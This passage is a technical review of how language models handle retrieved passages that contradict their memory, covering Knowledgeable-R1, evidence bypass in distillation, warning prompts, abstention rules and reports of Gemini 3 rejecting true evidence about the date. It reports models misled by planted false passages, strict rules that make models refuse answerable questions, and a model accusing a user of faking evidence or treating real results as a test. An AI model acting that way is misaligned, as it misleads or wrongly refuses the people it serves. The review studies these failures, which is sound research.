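In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, usually a larger one. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) explains why it matters which of them writes the training text. If the teacher writes it, the student never practices continuing from its own, different beginnings. In on-policy distillation the student writes the response, and at each token the teacher gives its own probabilities for what should come next. With $x$ for the question and document, $y$ for the response, $\pi_\theta$ for the student and $\pi_T$ for the teacher, Xu and colleagues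 minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The dataset's answer doesn't appear in this loss.

### Knowledgeable-R1

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to rely on memory when passages mislead them. This is hard to teach with plain GRPO. Suppose a model is given the false report about Kelly in June and answers "Kelly" every time. All its answers earn zero reward, so training never reinforces the correct answer, "Biden".

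Knowledgeable-R1 has the model answer each question both with and without the passages. Training rewards the answers written without passages as closed-book answers when they are correct, and also places them after the input that includes the passages, as if the model had written them there. "Biden" therefore becomes a candidate answer to the Kelly input even if the model would never have produced it from that input.

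A local advantage compares an answer only with others written from the same input. A global advantage compares an answer with all candidates for the input that includes passages, both those written with the passages and those brought over from memory. Answers written with passages receive the sum of both advantages, and those brought over from memory receive only the global one.

In the hypothetical example below, the model writes four answers each way. The June passage is the false report about Kelly, and the August passage is the true report about Harris.

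| Input | Candidate answer | Reward | Local | Global | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | "Biden" from memory (3 times) | 1 | None | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| June | "Harris" from memory (once) | 0 | None | −0.77 | −0.77β |
| June | "Kelly" with the passage (4 times) | 0 | 0 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| August | "Biden" from memory (4 times) | 0 | None | −0.58 | −0.58β |
| August | "Harris" with the passage (twice) | 1 | +1.00 | +1.73 | +2.73 |
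| August | "Biden" with the passage (twice) | 0 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.58 |

The factor β makes the method favor memory. Lin and colleagues found that answers written with passages often earn more during training, which could drive the remembered answers out. They therefore reduce the penalty for remembered answers that do badly:

$$T(\hat{A}) = \begin{cases} \hat{A} & \text{if } \hat{A} > 0 \\ \beta \hat{A} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad 0.01 \le \beta \le 1$$

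They reset β during training to balance the total advantages of the two kinds of answer. Because the advantages within each comparison group add up to zero, their rule simplifies to $\beta = 2P/N - 1$, where $P$ is the sum of the remembered answers' positive advantages and $N$ is the absolute value of the sum of their negative advantages. β is therefore at its minimum of 0.01 whenever $P$ is less than about half of $N$. On one test dataset, it fell from 0.23 to 0.01 within eight training steps. After that, training fully rewarded correct remembered answers but barely penalized incorrect ones.

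This seems likely to cause overcorrection, a term Lin and colleagues use themselves. In their example, a country has changed its capital, and the model should trust the passage because it is more recent. They give answers written with passages the extra local advantage for this reason. In the August example, this term raises the reward for "Harris" and the penalty for "Biden" when the model has read the report. β doesn't reduce that penalty, so training still discourages "Biden" in that case.

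### Results with good and bad passages

The comparison with plain GRPO is fair in that both methods use the same training data and the same total number of sampled answers. Lin and colleagues took the correct, wrong and self-conflicting passages from ConFiQA, a benchmark of true and altered contexts. *Parameters vs. Context* describes its three parts: single-step questions (QA), multi-step questions with one false step in the altered version (MR), and multi-step questions with several false steps (MC). The irrelevant passages accompany questions from a Chinese pharmacists' examination. All scores count exact matches with the true answer.

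| Passages | Test | Qwen2.5-7B, no training | Plain GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B, no training | Plain GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | MR | 65.7% | 77.6% | 75.1% | 64.9% | 78.1% | 73.8% |
| Correct | MC | 66.4% | 77.4% | 75.5% | 62.0% | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| Correct | QA | 74.4% | 80.0% | 80.9% | 76.4% | 82.6% | 80.0% |
| Wrong | MR | 13.5% | 26.9% | 43.9% | 22.9% | 41.6% | 55.4% |
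| Wrong | MC | 8.1% | 19.7% | 37.3% | 16.3% | 35.7% | 41.1% |
| Wrong | QA | 11.3% | 26.0% | 29.4% | 24.9% | 39.3% | 44.6% |
| Self-conflicting | ConFiQA | 59.5% | 75.3% | 76.3% | 61.2% | 76.6% | 73.7% |
| Irrelevant | ExplainPE | 62.2% | 66.5% | 67.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% | 49.6% |
| Partly relevant | HotpotQA | 20.4% | 27.9% | 31.5% | 24.4% | 34.8% | 37.1% |
| Partly relevant | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 22.5% | 34.0% | 37.5% | 23.5% | 41.2% | 45.4% |
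| Partly relevant | MuSiQue | 6.4% | 11.8% | 12.0% | 8.2% | 16.6% | 14.7% |

Knowledgeable-R1 resists wrong passages much better than plain GRPO, by up to 17.6 points. Its results with self-conflicting passages are mixed. Lin and colleagues claim it gets the best result on these passages for both models, but in their table Llama did better with plain GRPO.

The Knowledgeable-R1 paper also claims that the method causes no degradation when passages are fully accurate. This is true compared with the untrained models, but Knowledgeable-R1 scored lower than plain GRPO in four of the six tests with correct passages. The largest drop was on the MC questions with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 59.8% with Knowledgeable-R1 and 70.6% with GRPO.

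Lin and colleagues acknowledge the gap on correct passages and show that developers can adjust it. Doubling the weight on answers written with passages raised Qwen2.5-7B's MC score with correct passages from 75.5% to 78.0%, slightly above plain GRPO. Accuracy with wrong passages fell from 37.3% to 32.7%, still 13 points above plain GRPO.

#### When the correct passage contradicts memory

The scores for correct passages include questions that the model could already answer. Lin and colleagues separately report accuracy on those questions, which makes it possible to work out accuracy on the rest. If the untrained model answers a share $m$ of the questions correctly from memory, and its accuracy on them with correct passages is $A$, then

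$$F = \frac{\text{overall accuracy} - mA}{1-m}$$

is its accuracy where memory fails and the passage has the answer.

| Correct passages, memory wrong | No training | Plain GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MR | 58.0% | 71.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MC | 59.6% | 72.2% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA | 65.2% | 72.0% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MR | 54.4% | 70.6% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MC | 52.9% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
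| Llama-3.1-8B, QA | 62.8% | 71.9% | 67.6% |

Both models made better use of surprising correct passages after training, even though the training deliberately reinforced memory, so these figures don't show overcorrection. But practice on ConFiQA questions explains much of the improvement, because plain GRPO produced it too. Knowledgeable-R1 scored 3 to 5 points lower than plain GRPO in four tests and about 1 point higher in the other two.

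The asymmetric step seems responsible for part of the loss. Without the adaptive β, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on surprising correct passages was 72.7% on MC and 74.6% on QA, higher than with the full method. But the model was also much more easily misled. When its memory was right and the MC passages were wrong, its accuracy was 52.2%, compared with 79.6% with the full method.

The memories here were probably weak, as in RPO's test on PopQA. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 25% to 32% of the questions correctly without passages, so many of its wrong answers may have been guesses.

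#### Changing the share of bad passages

Lin and colleagues also trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on different mixtures of correct and wrong passages, which is close to the test of the base-rate argument proposed earlier. These are the results on MR questions.

| Wrong passages in training | Plain GRPO, correct passages | Knowledgeable-R1, correct passages | Plain GRPO, wrong passages | Knowledgeable-R1, wrong passages |
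|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.6% | 72.1% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 74.9% | 73.8% | 20.0% | 29.3% |
| 50% | 77.6% | 75.1% | 26.9% | 43.9% |

Models trained with more wrong passages were more accurate on correct ones. This is compatible with the idea that bad training passages make a model ignore good ones, because the model's memory was right on only about 27% of questions, so $r$ was still well above $m$ even with half the passages wrong. Among conflicts in that mixture, the passage would be right about 42% of the time and memory about 16%. Following the passage was still the better policy, so under the base-rate argument we wouldn't expect the model to switch to memory here. Repeating the experiment on questions the model mostly knows would be a harder test of the idea.

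Lin and colleagues conclude that their method teaches a model when a passage is unreliable, rather than how often passages are wrong. Accuracy on correct passages did not fall, which supports their conclusion. Still, resistance to wrong passages depended heavily on their share of the mixture. The method led plain GRPO by only 3 points when that share was 1%, and by 17 points when it was 50%.

### Other tests of memory reinforcement

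In *SPARK*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with Knowledgeable-R1 as a baseline for their method. They used low-rank adaptation and different training data, then measured how often the models followed ConFiQA's conflicting contexts. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 27.2% to 19.4% on QA, from 18.5% to 14.7% on MC, and from 21.3% to 20.8% on MR. For Qwen3-1.7B, it rose by about a percentage point or less on all three.

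They also tested Qwen3-8B with correct passages on questions where its memory was wrong. On six datasets, its score (measured by partial word matches) changed by less than two points, and the average stayed at about 66%. The model had therefore become less likely to follow invented facts but no less likely to accept true corrections. A researcher who ran only the ConFiQA test could have reported overcorrection where there was little or none.

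A weakness of this reproduction, however, is that Knowledgeable-R1 improved the model's resistance by less than two points on every dataset when its memory was right and the passage wrong. The training may have had little effect, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own.

Results from the supervised method in *Parameters vs. Context* suggest that models don't have to trade the ability to use correct passages for the ability to resist wrong ones. The method labels each training example by whether memory, the passage or both support the true answer, so some examples explicitly reward overruling a wrong memory. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 86.9% to 91.1% on ConFiQA's correct passages and 37.5% to 47.6% on the wrong ones, better than Knowledgeable-R1 on every part. Some of this advantage comes from a separate penalty for cutting answers short, without which the score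 on correct MR passages fell from 90.9% to 83.0%. The comparison also reuses Lin and colleagues' published scores rather than rerunning their method.

### Evidence bypass in on-policy distillation

Xu and colleagues used distillation to make a small model more accurate at answering questions about scientific papers. They were not training it to resist bad passages, and the standard training set contained only the original documents. Even so, the small model became more likely to keep its answer when the document changed.

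The student was Qwen3-4B, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. Most of the experiments used QASPER, a dataset of 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing. To test whether the student relied on the document, Xu and colleagues edited the passage that determines the answer and updated every mention that depended on it. In one of their illustrations, a method that "improves calibration" becomes one that "worsens calibration". The question and the rest of the paper stay the same. Reviewers checked each test pair before any model received it.

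Each document also has three control versions. One paraphrases the evidence without changing the answer, another adds irrelevant paragraphs, and the third removes the evidence, so the right response is to say that the document is insufficient.

| Training | Original document | Paraphrase | Edited document | Keeps old answer | Abstains when evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 48.7% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 22.0% |
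| Fine-tuning on answers | 50.2% | 49.9% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 19.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's reasoning | 51.4% | 51.0% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 16.0% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 51.9% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 14.4% |

Distillation raised accuracy on the original documents by 3.4 points and lowered it on the edited ones by 5.3 points. Xu and colleagues use the term "evidence bypass" for cases where the model keeps its old answer after the document is edited. They measure it only on questions that the model got right with the original document, so the untrained and trained models are scored on slightly different sets of questions. Across all questions, the share of old answers still almost doubles after training, from about 10% to 19%.

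The controls make it unlikely that the student was reacting to edits in general. Accuracy on paraphrases rose almost as much as on the originals, and irrelevant paragraphs left most of the gain intact. The student did worse only when the evidence changed or disappeared. The test prompt also told it to use only the supplied document, so answering from what it knew about the real paper went against its instructions.

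Xu and colleagues divided the questions into four groups by how strongly the untrained student preferred the original answer without seeing the document. Bypass grew most where the student already preferred that answer.

| Keeps old answer | Weakest preference | Second | Third | Strongest preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12% | 16% | 21% | 29% |
| On-policy distillation | 17% | 24% | 34% | 49% |
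| Increase | 5 points | 8 points | 13 points | 20 points |

The preference could come from memory of the paper, or from the general pattern that most published papers report that a new method improves results. Either way, distillation strengthened it. On PeerQA, a smaller set of questions taken from peer reviews, the same student gained 2.1 points on original documents and lost 2.6 on edited ones.

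#### Showing the teacher where to look

A long paper can be hard for the teacher to use as well. In another run, Xu and colleagues gave the teacher the exact passage that determines the answer, while the student still saw only the question and the document. Training raised the student's accuracy to 60.6% on original documents and 52.6% on edited ones, and reduced the share of cases in which it kept its old answer to 14.8%.

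This result limits what Proposition 1 can explain. Each question still came with only one document, so the student could reach the same loss by reading the document or by answering from memory, yet it got better at reading. Equal loss therefore makes a drift towards memory possible but not inevitable, and the outcome also depends on what the teacher teaches from the document.

It is less certain that the student gained because the passage told the teacher where the evidence was. In mathematics experiments in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026), giving the teacher extra context helped even when that context didn't contain the right solution. Giving the teacher an unrelated passage from the same paper would show how much of Xu and colleagues' gain depends on the evidence.

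Evidence bypass also differs from a problem described in *When Context Returns* (2026). There, only the teacher saw a hint during training, and the student learned to do without it. Giving the student the hint afterward lowered accuracy in 8 of 14 setups. Xu and colleagues' student, by contrast, had the document throughout training and still came to depend on it less.

### Evidence-Paired distillation

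To reduce bypass, Xu and colleagues developed Evidence-Paired distillation, which gives each question two documents that support different answers. A model that ignores the documents can't match both answers, whereas SCOPE's matched contexts require the same response.

Each training step works as follows:

1. The student receives question $q$ with document $D^0$, which supports answer $a^0$, and separately with $D^1$, which supports $a^1$.
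2. It writes a response to each input, and the teacher, given the same question and document, supplies its probabilities at every token. This produces two ordinary distillation losses.
3. The student scores both short answers under both documents. The score $s(a \mid x)$ is the average log probability of the answer's tokens given input $x$.
4. A margin loss penalizes the student unless the supported answer beats the other one by at least $m$ under each document.

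With $x^0$ and $x^1$ for the two inputs, the margin loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \left[m - s(a^0 \mid x^0) + s(a^1 \mid x^0)\right]_+ + \left[m - s(a^1 \mid x^1) + s(a^0 \mid x^1)\right]_+$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if positive and zero otherwise. The total loss is the average of the two distillation losses plus $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}$. Xu and colleagues set $m = 0.20$ and $\lambda = 0.50$.

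The question about the Democratic candidate makes a natural pair, with the June report that names Biden and the August report that names Harris. Suppose the student prefers Biden under both:

| Document | Score for "Biden" | Score for "Harris" | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| June report | −0.2 | −2.0 | $[0.2 + 0.2 - 2.0]_+ = 0$ |
| August report | −0.5 | −1.2 | $[0.2 + 1.2 - 0.5]_+ = 0.9$ |

If the distillation losses are 0.1 and 0.3, the total is $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.65$. The margin loss comes entirely from the August report, where training raises the score of "Harris" and lowers that of "Biden". This loss reaches zero once "Harris" leads by 0.2, which for one-token answers means making it about 22% more probable than "Biden". A student that ignored the documents would have the same scores for both reports, so its margin loss could not fall below $2m$, or 0.4.

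#### How much it recovers

The variants below show the effect of each part of the method on QASPER.

| Training | Original document | Edited document | Keeps old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Standard distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| Distillation on both documents, no margin | 52.1% | 38.5% | 27.2% |
| Distillation on both, plus ordinary training on the answers | 52.5% | 40.9% | 26.7% |
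| Training on the answers for both, no teacher | 50.5% | 42.0% | 25.3% |
| Evidence-Paired distillation | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% |

The full method recovers 3.5 of the 5.3 points (66%) that standard distillation lost on edited documents, but loses half a point on the originals. Across two student sizes and both datasets, it recovers 54% to 66% of the loss and keeps 80% to 85% of the accuracy gain.

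The repair is only partial. The student still does worse on edited documents than it did before any training, and it keeps its old answer more often. On questions where its initial preference was strongest, it keeps that answer in 35% of cases, compared with 49% after standard distillation and 29% before any training.

Adding the second document without the margin made the student give up its old answer more often, but not find the new one more often. Low retention can therefore include switches to wrong answers, as it did in Kortukov and colleagues' tests. Training directly on the two answers, without a teacher, scored within a point of the full method on edited documents. Much of the benefit seems to come from paired documents with clear targets, and less from distillation itself.

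The method requires someone to edit and check a second document for every question. Like KAFT, it doesn't train the student to resist a false document, such as the report about Kelly. Xu and colleagues warn against using a model's adherence to edited documents as a general measure of trustworthiness.

### Reinforcing memory on purpose and by accident

It seems odd that training designed to strengthen memory made models better at using surprising correct passages, while training aimed only at accuracy made a model worse at following changed documents. The training data offer one possible explanation. Half of the ConFiQA passages in Lin and colleagues' training were correct, and most of those supplied an answer that the model didn't know. Their method rewarded the model for using these passages while also protecting remembered answers. Standard distillation gave Xu and colleagues' student model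 no second document that would have made its preferred answer wrong.

Differences between the tests could also produce this contrast. Lin and colleagues used true passages to correct wrong answers from memory, many of which were probably guesses. Xu and colleagues used altered documents to overturn answers the student had got right, and found the most damage where the student's preference was strongest. Li, Huang and colleagues found that a single model's results differed between these two kinds of test. Xu and colleagues' student might therefore accept genuine corrections better than its score on edited documents suggests, and Knowledgeable-R1 might do worse if it had to override strong memories.

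## Skeptical prompts and the behaviour of current models

Some researchers test how models handle good and bad passages without training them further. These tests show whether current models more often accept bad passages or ignore good ones. They can't show overcorrection, which is a change from how a model behaved before training. But comparing a model's answers with and without a prompt to distrust its passages shows how much distrust harms its answers. The models tested may already have had some robustness training, since developers seldom publish all the details of how they trained a model.

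### A one-sentence warning

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning on groups of cooperating models. In each group, three copies of one model discuss a question for several turns and then vote. All of them try to answer correctly, but some have read a passage that points to a wrong answer. The experiments tested three open models (Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B) on multi-step factual questions, moral judgments, and filling in a missing word in a sentence.

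The warning tells every copy that extra information may be wrong and that it should check this information against its own knowledge and the task.

| Passage | Change in accuracy with the warning |
|---|---|
| False, read by all three copies | Clear gain in 8 of 9 tests, up to 18 points |
| False, read by one copy | Gain of 6 to 10 points in 4 of 9 tests |
| Relevant and true, read by one or all three copies | Between −6 and +3 points, no clear change |
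| None | Between −6 and +3 points, no clear change |

The warning recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Without it, accuracy was 14 to 47 points lower when all three copies were given a false passage than when none were.

Becker and colleagues conclude that developers can use the warning without knowing whether the passages are reliable. The evidence from true passages is weaker than this suggests. Each of those tests had only 98 to 148 questions, so a drop of six points could be chance or a real effect. The models also got most of the moral and missing-word questions right without a passage, so a true one seldom contradicted them. The factual questions are a better test, because Llama-3.3 and GPT-OSS got only just over half of them right without help. But the prompt for the true passages called for a helpful fact that didn't give the answer outright, whereas the Harris report does give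 it. Still, the small loss of accuracy agrees with MIST, where a similar warning lowered accuracy with correct contexts by less than two points.

Some older models couldn't make good use of a warning. In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) told six models to give the answer they thought correct if they judged the context to be wrong or misleading. With one false passage, this warning generally helped GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B and Claude 3.5, but it sometimes hurt GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B. Results were similar with true passages that were on topic but might lack the answer. Even with the warning, the models did worse with a false passage than with no passage.

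Su and colleagues link the difference to the models' knowledge and reasoning ability. This suggests that instructing a model to check passages against its memory works when the memory is right, but can lead the model to reject correct passages when the memory is outdated. For example, a model might reject the August report about Harris because it conflicts with an outdated memory of Biden.

### Putting the model's own answer in the prompt

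*Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 1,500 questions with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. In one version, the model first answered without the passages, and the next prompt included that answer along with the passages.

One of their measures, the no-degradation rate, is the share of tests in which retrieval leaves the answer at least as good as before:

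$$\text{NDR} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{q,k,o} \mathbb{1}\big[f(q,k,o) \ge f(q,0)\big]$$

Here $f(q,k,o)$ is the correctness of the answer to question $q$ with $k$ passages in order $o$, $f(q,0)$ is the correctness of the closed-book answer, and $Z$ is the number of tests. Two other measures check whether answers stay as good when passages are added and whether they stay consistent when the order changes.

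With an ordinary prompt, all 11 models scored above 80% on all three measures. Adding the draft answer consistently raised the combined score but also seemed to limit the highest accuracy that models reached at any number of passages.

The measures may explain part of this trade-off, because a model that ignored every passage would score 100% on all three measures, as it would on Zhang and colleagues' measure of noise robustness. If the draft made models less willing to accept corrections, robustness would rise and the best accuracy would fall, as happened here. Cao and colleagues suggest that the draft works as an anchor, although they don't count the missed corrections separately.

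With the ordinary prompt, models also showed considerable overtrust in retrieved passages. Mistral-Large did worse with the passages than without them on about 14% of the questions. Larger models sometimes had lower no-degradation rates than smaller ones, because they knew more answers that a passage could make them get wrong.

### The cost of rejecting every conflict

A stricter approach is for the model to refuse to answer whenever the passages contradict its memory. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested this on three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. In the misleading condition, one of five passages supported a wrong answer and the other four contained no answer, so the correct response was to abstain. In the good condition, annotators had linked all five passages to the question's answer.

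| Instruction or rule | Answers given with a misleading passage | Answers given with good passages | Correct answers lost with good passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice about abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstain if the passages don't contain enough information | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition |
| Reason about this before deciding | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Abstain if the answer differs from a confident closed-book answer | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
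| Abstain if a passage contradicts a confident closed-book answer | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The last column covers questions that the model answered correctly with good passages under the second instruction. The strictest rule discarded half of these correct answers. Some of the conflicts weren't real, because the rule compared words and could treat two phrasings of the same answer as different. The models' closed-book accuracy was also only 12.0% on the questions used in the misleading condition, so a conflict with their memory is little reason to think the passage is wrong.

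This loss comes from a rule that someone added to the system, so it isn't overcorrection. But the loss does show how much a model could lose if training taught it a similar rule and its memory was often wrong.

### How models respond to false and irrelevant passages

Models often accept false passages, so the warnings had a real error to correct. When one copy of a model worked alone in Becker and colleagues' experiments, a relevant false passage lowered its accuracy by 12 to 43 points. Irrelevant passages and meaningless filler usually lowered it by at most 6 points.

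Setiawan's models gave 2,350 answers in the misleading condition, across all five instructions and rules. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted answer, 36.2% were wrong in another way, and 4.3% were correct. The models abstained in about 71% of the misleading cases, so the planted answer appeared in about 18% of all responses. Their closed-book accuracy was 12.0%, so they could seldom have answered correctly from memory.

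The prompt matters here too, because it included an instruction to answer using only the passages. Instructions like this can stop a model from using its memory at all. In Fasolino's *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a version of Llama 3.1 8B was instructed to answer only from the context or reply "Not enough information". Given three true but irrelevant passages, it abstained in all 147 runs, though it could answer many of the questions from memory, scoring 83.7% when asked to do so.

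Those abstentions followed the prompt's instructions, so they aren't a reasoning failure, but they lowered the model's score. With unaltered retrieved passages, it scored 77.6%, about six points below its closed-book score, mainly because the search system missed useful evidence for some questions. The 147 runs cover only 37 distinct questions, so they don't show that the model would abstain every time on a wider set.

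Fasolino then altered some of the retrieved passages by changing names or numbers or by inserting negations.

| Passages altered, out of three | Previously correct answers lost | Answers repeating an inserted falsehood | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The second column overstates how often the model accepted the false text, because abstentions also count as lost answers. More than half of the responses that repeated a falsehood also declined to commit to an answer. Still, the model's knowledge of the facts gave it little protection, because the prompt instructed it not to use that knowledge.

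### Task wording and the strength of memory

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* gave five models the same false statements under different prompts. In one version, the model first answered from memory and then saw a source that disagreed. In another, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

| Share following the false statement | Statement alone | After answering, obscure subjects | After answering, popular subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
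|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

When the prompt said to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. How much the models rely on passages therefore depends on the prompt. GPT-5.5 would seem far too ready to accept passages in the first column and far too reluctant in the last, although its weights are the same. The prompt's wording also helps explain why the model in Fasolino's study never answered from memory.

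The strength of the memory made little difference to most of the models when they were given the statement alone, but it mattered much more after a model had committed to an answer. Claude and GPT-5.5 then followed the false statement in only about 71% of cases on popular subjects. This fits the effect of the draft answers in Cao and colleagues' experiments. A researcher who uses only prompts with the statement alone could miss this resistance. DeepSeek's low rates are harder to interpret, because about a quarter of its replies after committing to an answer gave neither answer.

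Every statement in this experiment was false, so the models did better when they followed the statements less often. But closed-book accuracy on the full set of questions was 62.0% for GPT-5.5 and 39.6% for DeepSeek. If the statements had been correct, telling the models to use their own knowledge would probably have made them keep many wrong answers.

One result suggests that models resist a false statement more often when their own answer was right. In a version that reminded the model of its earlier answer, Llama followed the false statement in 83.0% of cases where that answer had been wrong, but in only 56.6% where it had been right. The other four models showed little difference, and followed the statement in 82.0% to 98.3% of cases where their own answer had been wrong.

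### Is overcorrection common?

Overtrust looks like the more common error in current models. The MIST results also suggest this, since models from major developers gave far fewer right answers with misleading contexts and scored higher with correct ones. If these models often rejected passages that contradicted them, the first column above should also show them following passages much less often.

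This evidence counts against the claim that most current models ignore retrieved passages. But most of the tests used false passages, so it is weaker evidence against a narrower problem, in which models ignore passages that correctly report a recent change to a long-standing fact.

A model that trusts retrieved passages too much before training can still overcorrect afterwards. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, misleading contexts often fooled Llama-3.2-3B before training, but training it only on such contexts made it much worse at using correct ones.

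### Reports about Gemini

The best-known case of an assistant rejecting true information about the present involves Google's Gemini 3. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, tested it on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the model insisted that the year was 2024, even after he showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches. VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause* (2025) reports that it accused him of using fake images and engineered search results.

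The model had therefore seen search results, but a user had supplied them as screenshots. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had no internet connection at first, and that it accepted the date and apologized once it could get live information. A user can easily fake a screenshot, so some suspicion was reasonable, though the model was far too confident. The case clearly shows a strong, outdated memory overriding true evidence, but it is a weaker example of a RAG system rejecting passages it had retrieved itself.

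*Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post, quotes a Gemini model's reasoning in response to a question about the US vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House. The reasoning describes the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and concludes that the model is probably being tested. This is one user's account, and a model can express doubt about results in its reasoning and still use them in its answer.

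Neither case shows that robustness training was the cause. Gemini 3's training data ended in 2024, which could have given it a strong expectation about the date. Training on artificial scenarios could also lead a model to treat real events as part of a test. To find out whether robustness training contributed, Google would need to give the same search results to versions of the model from before and after that training.
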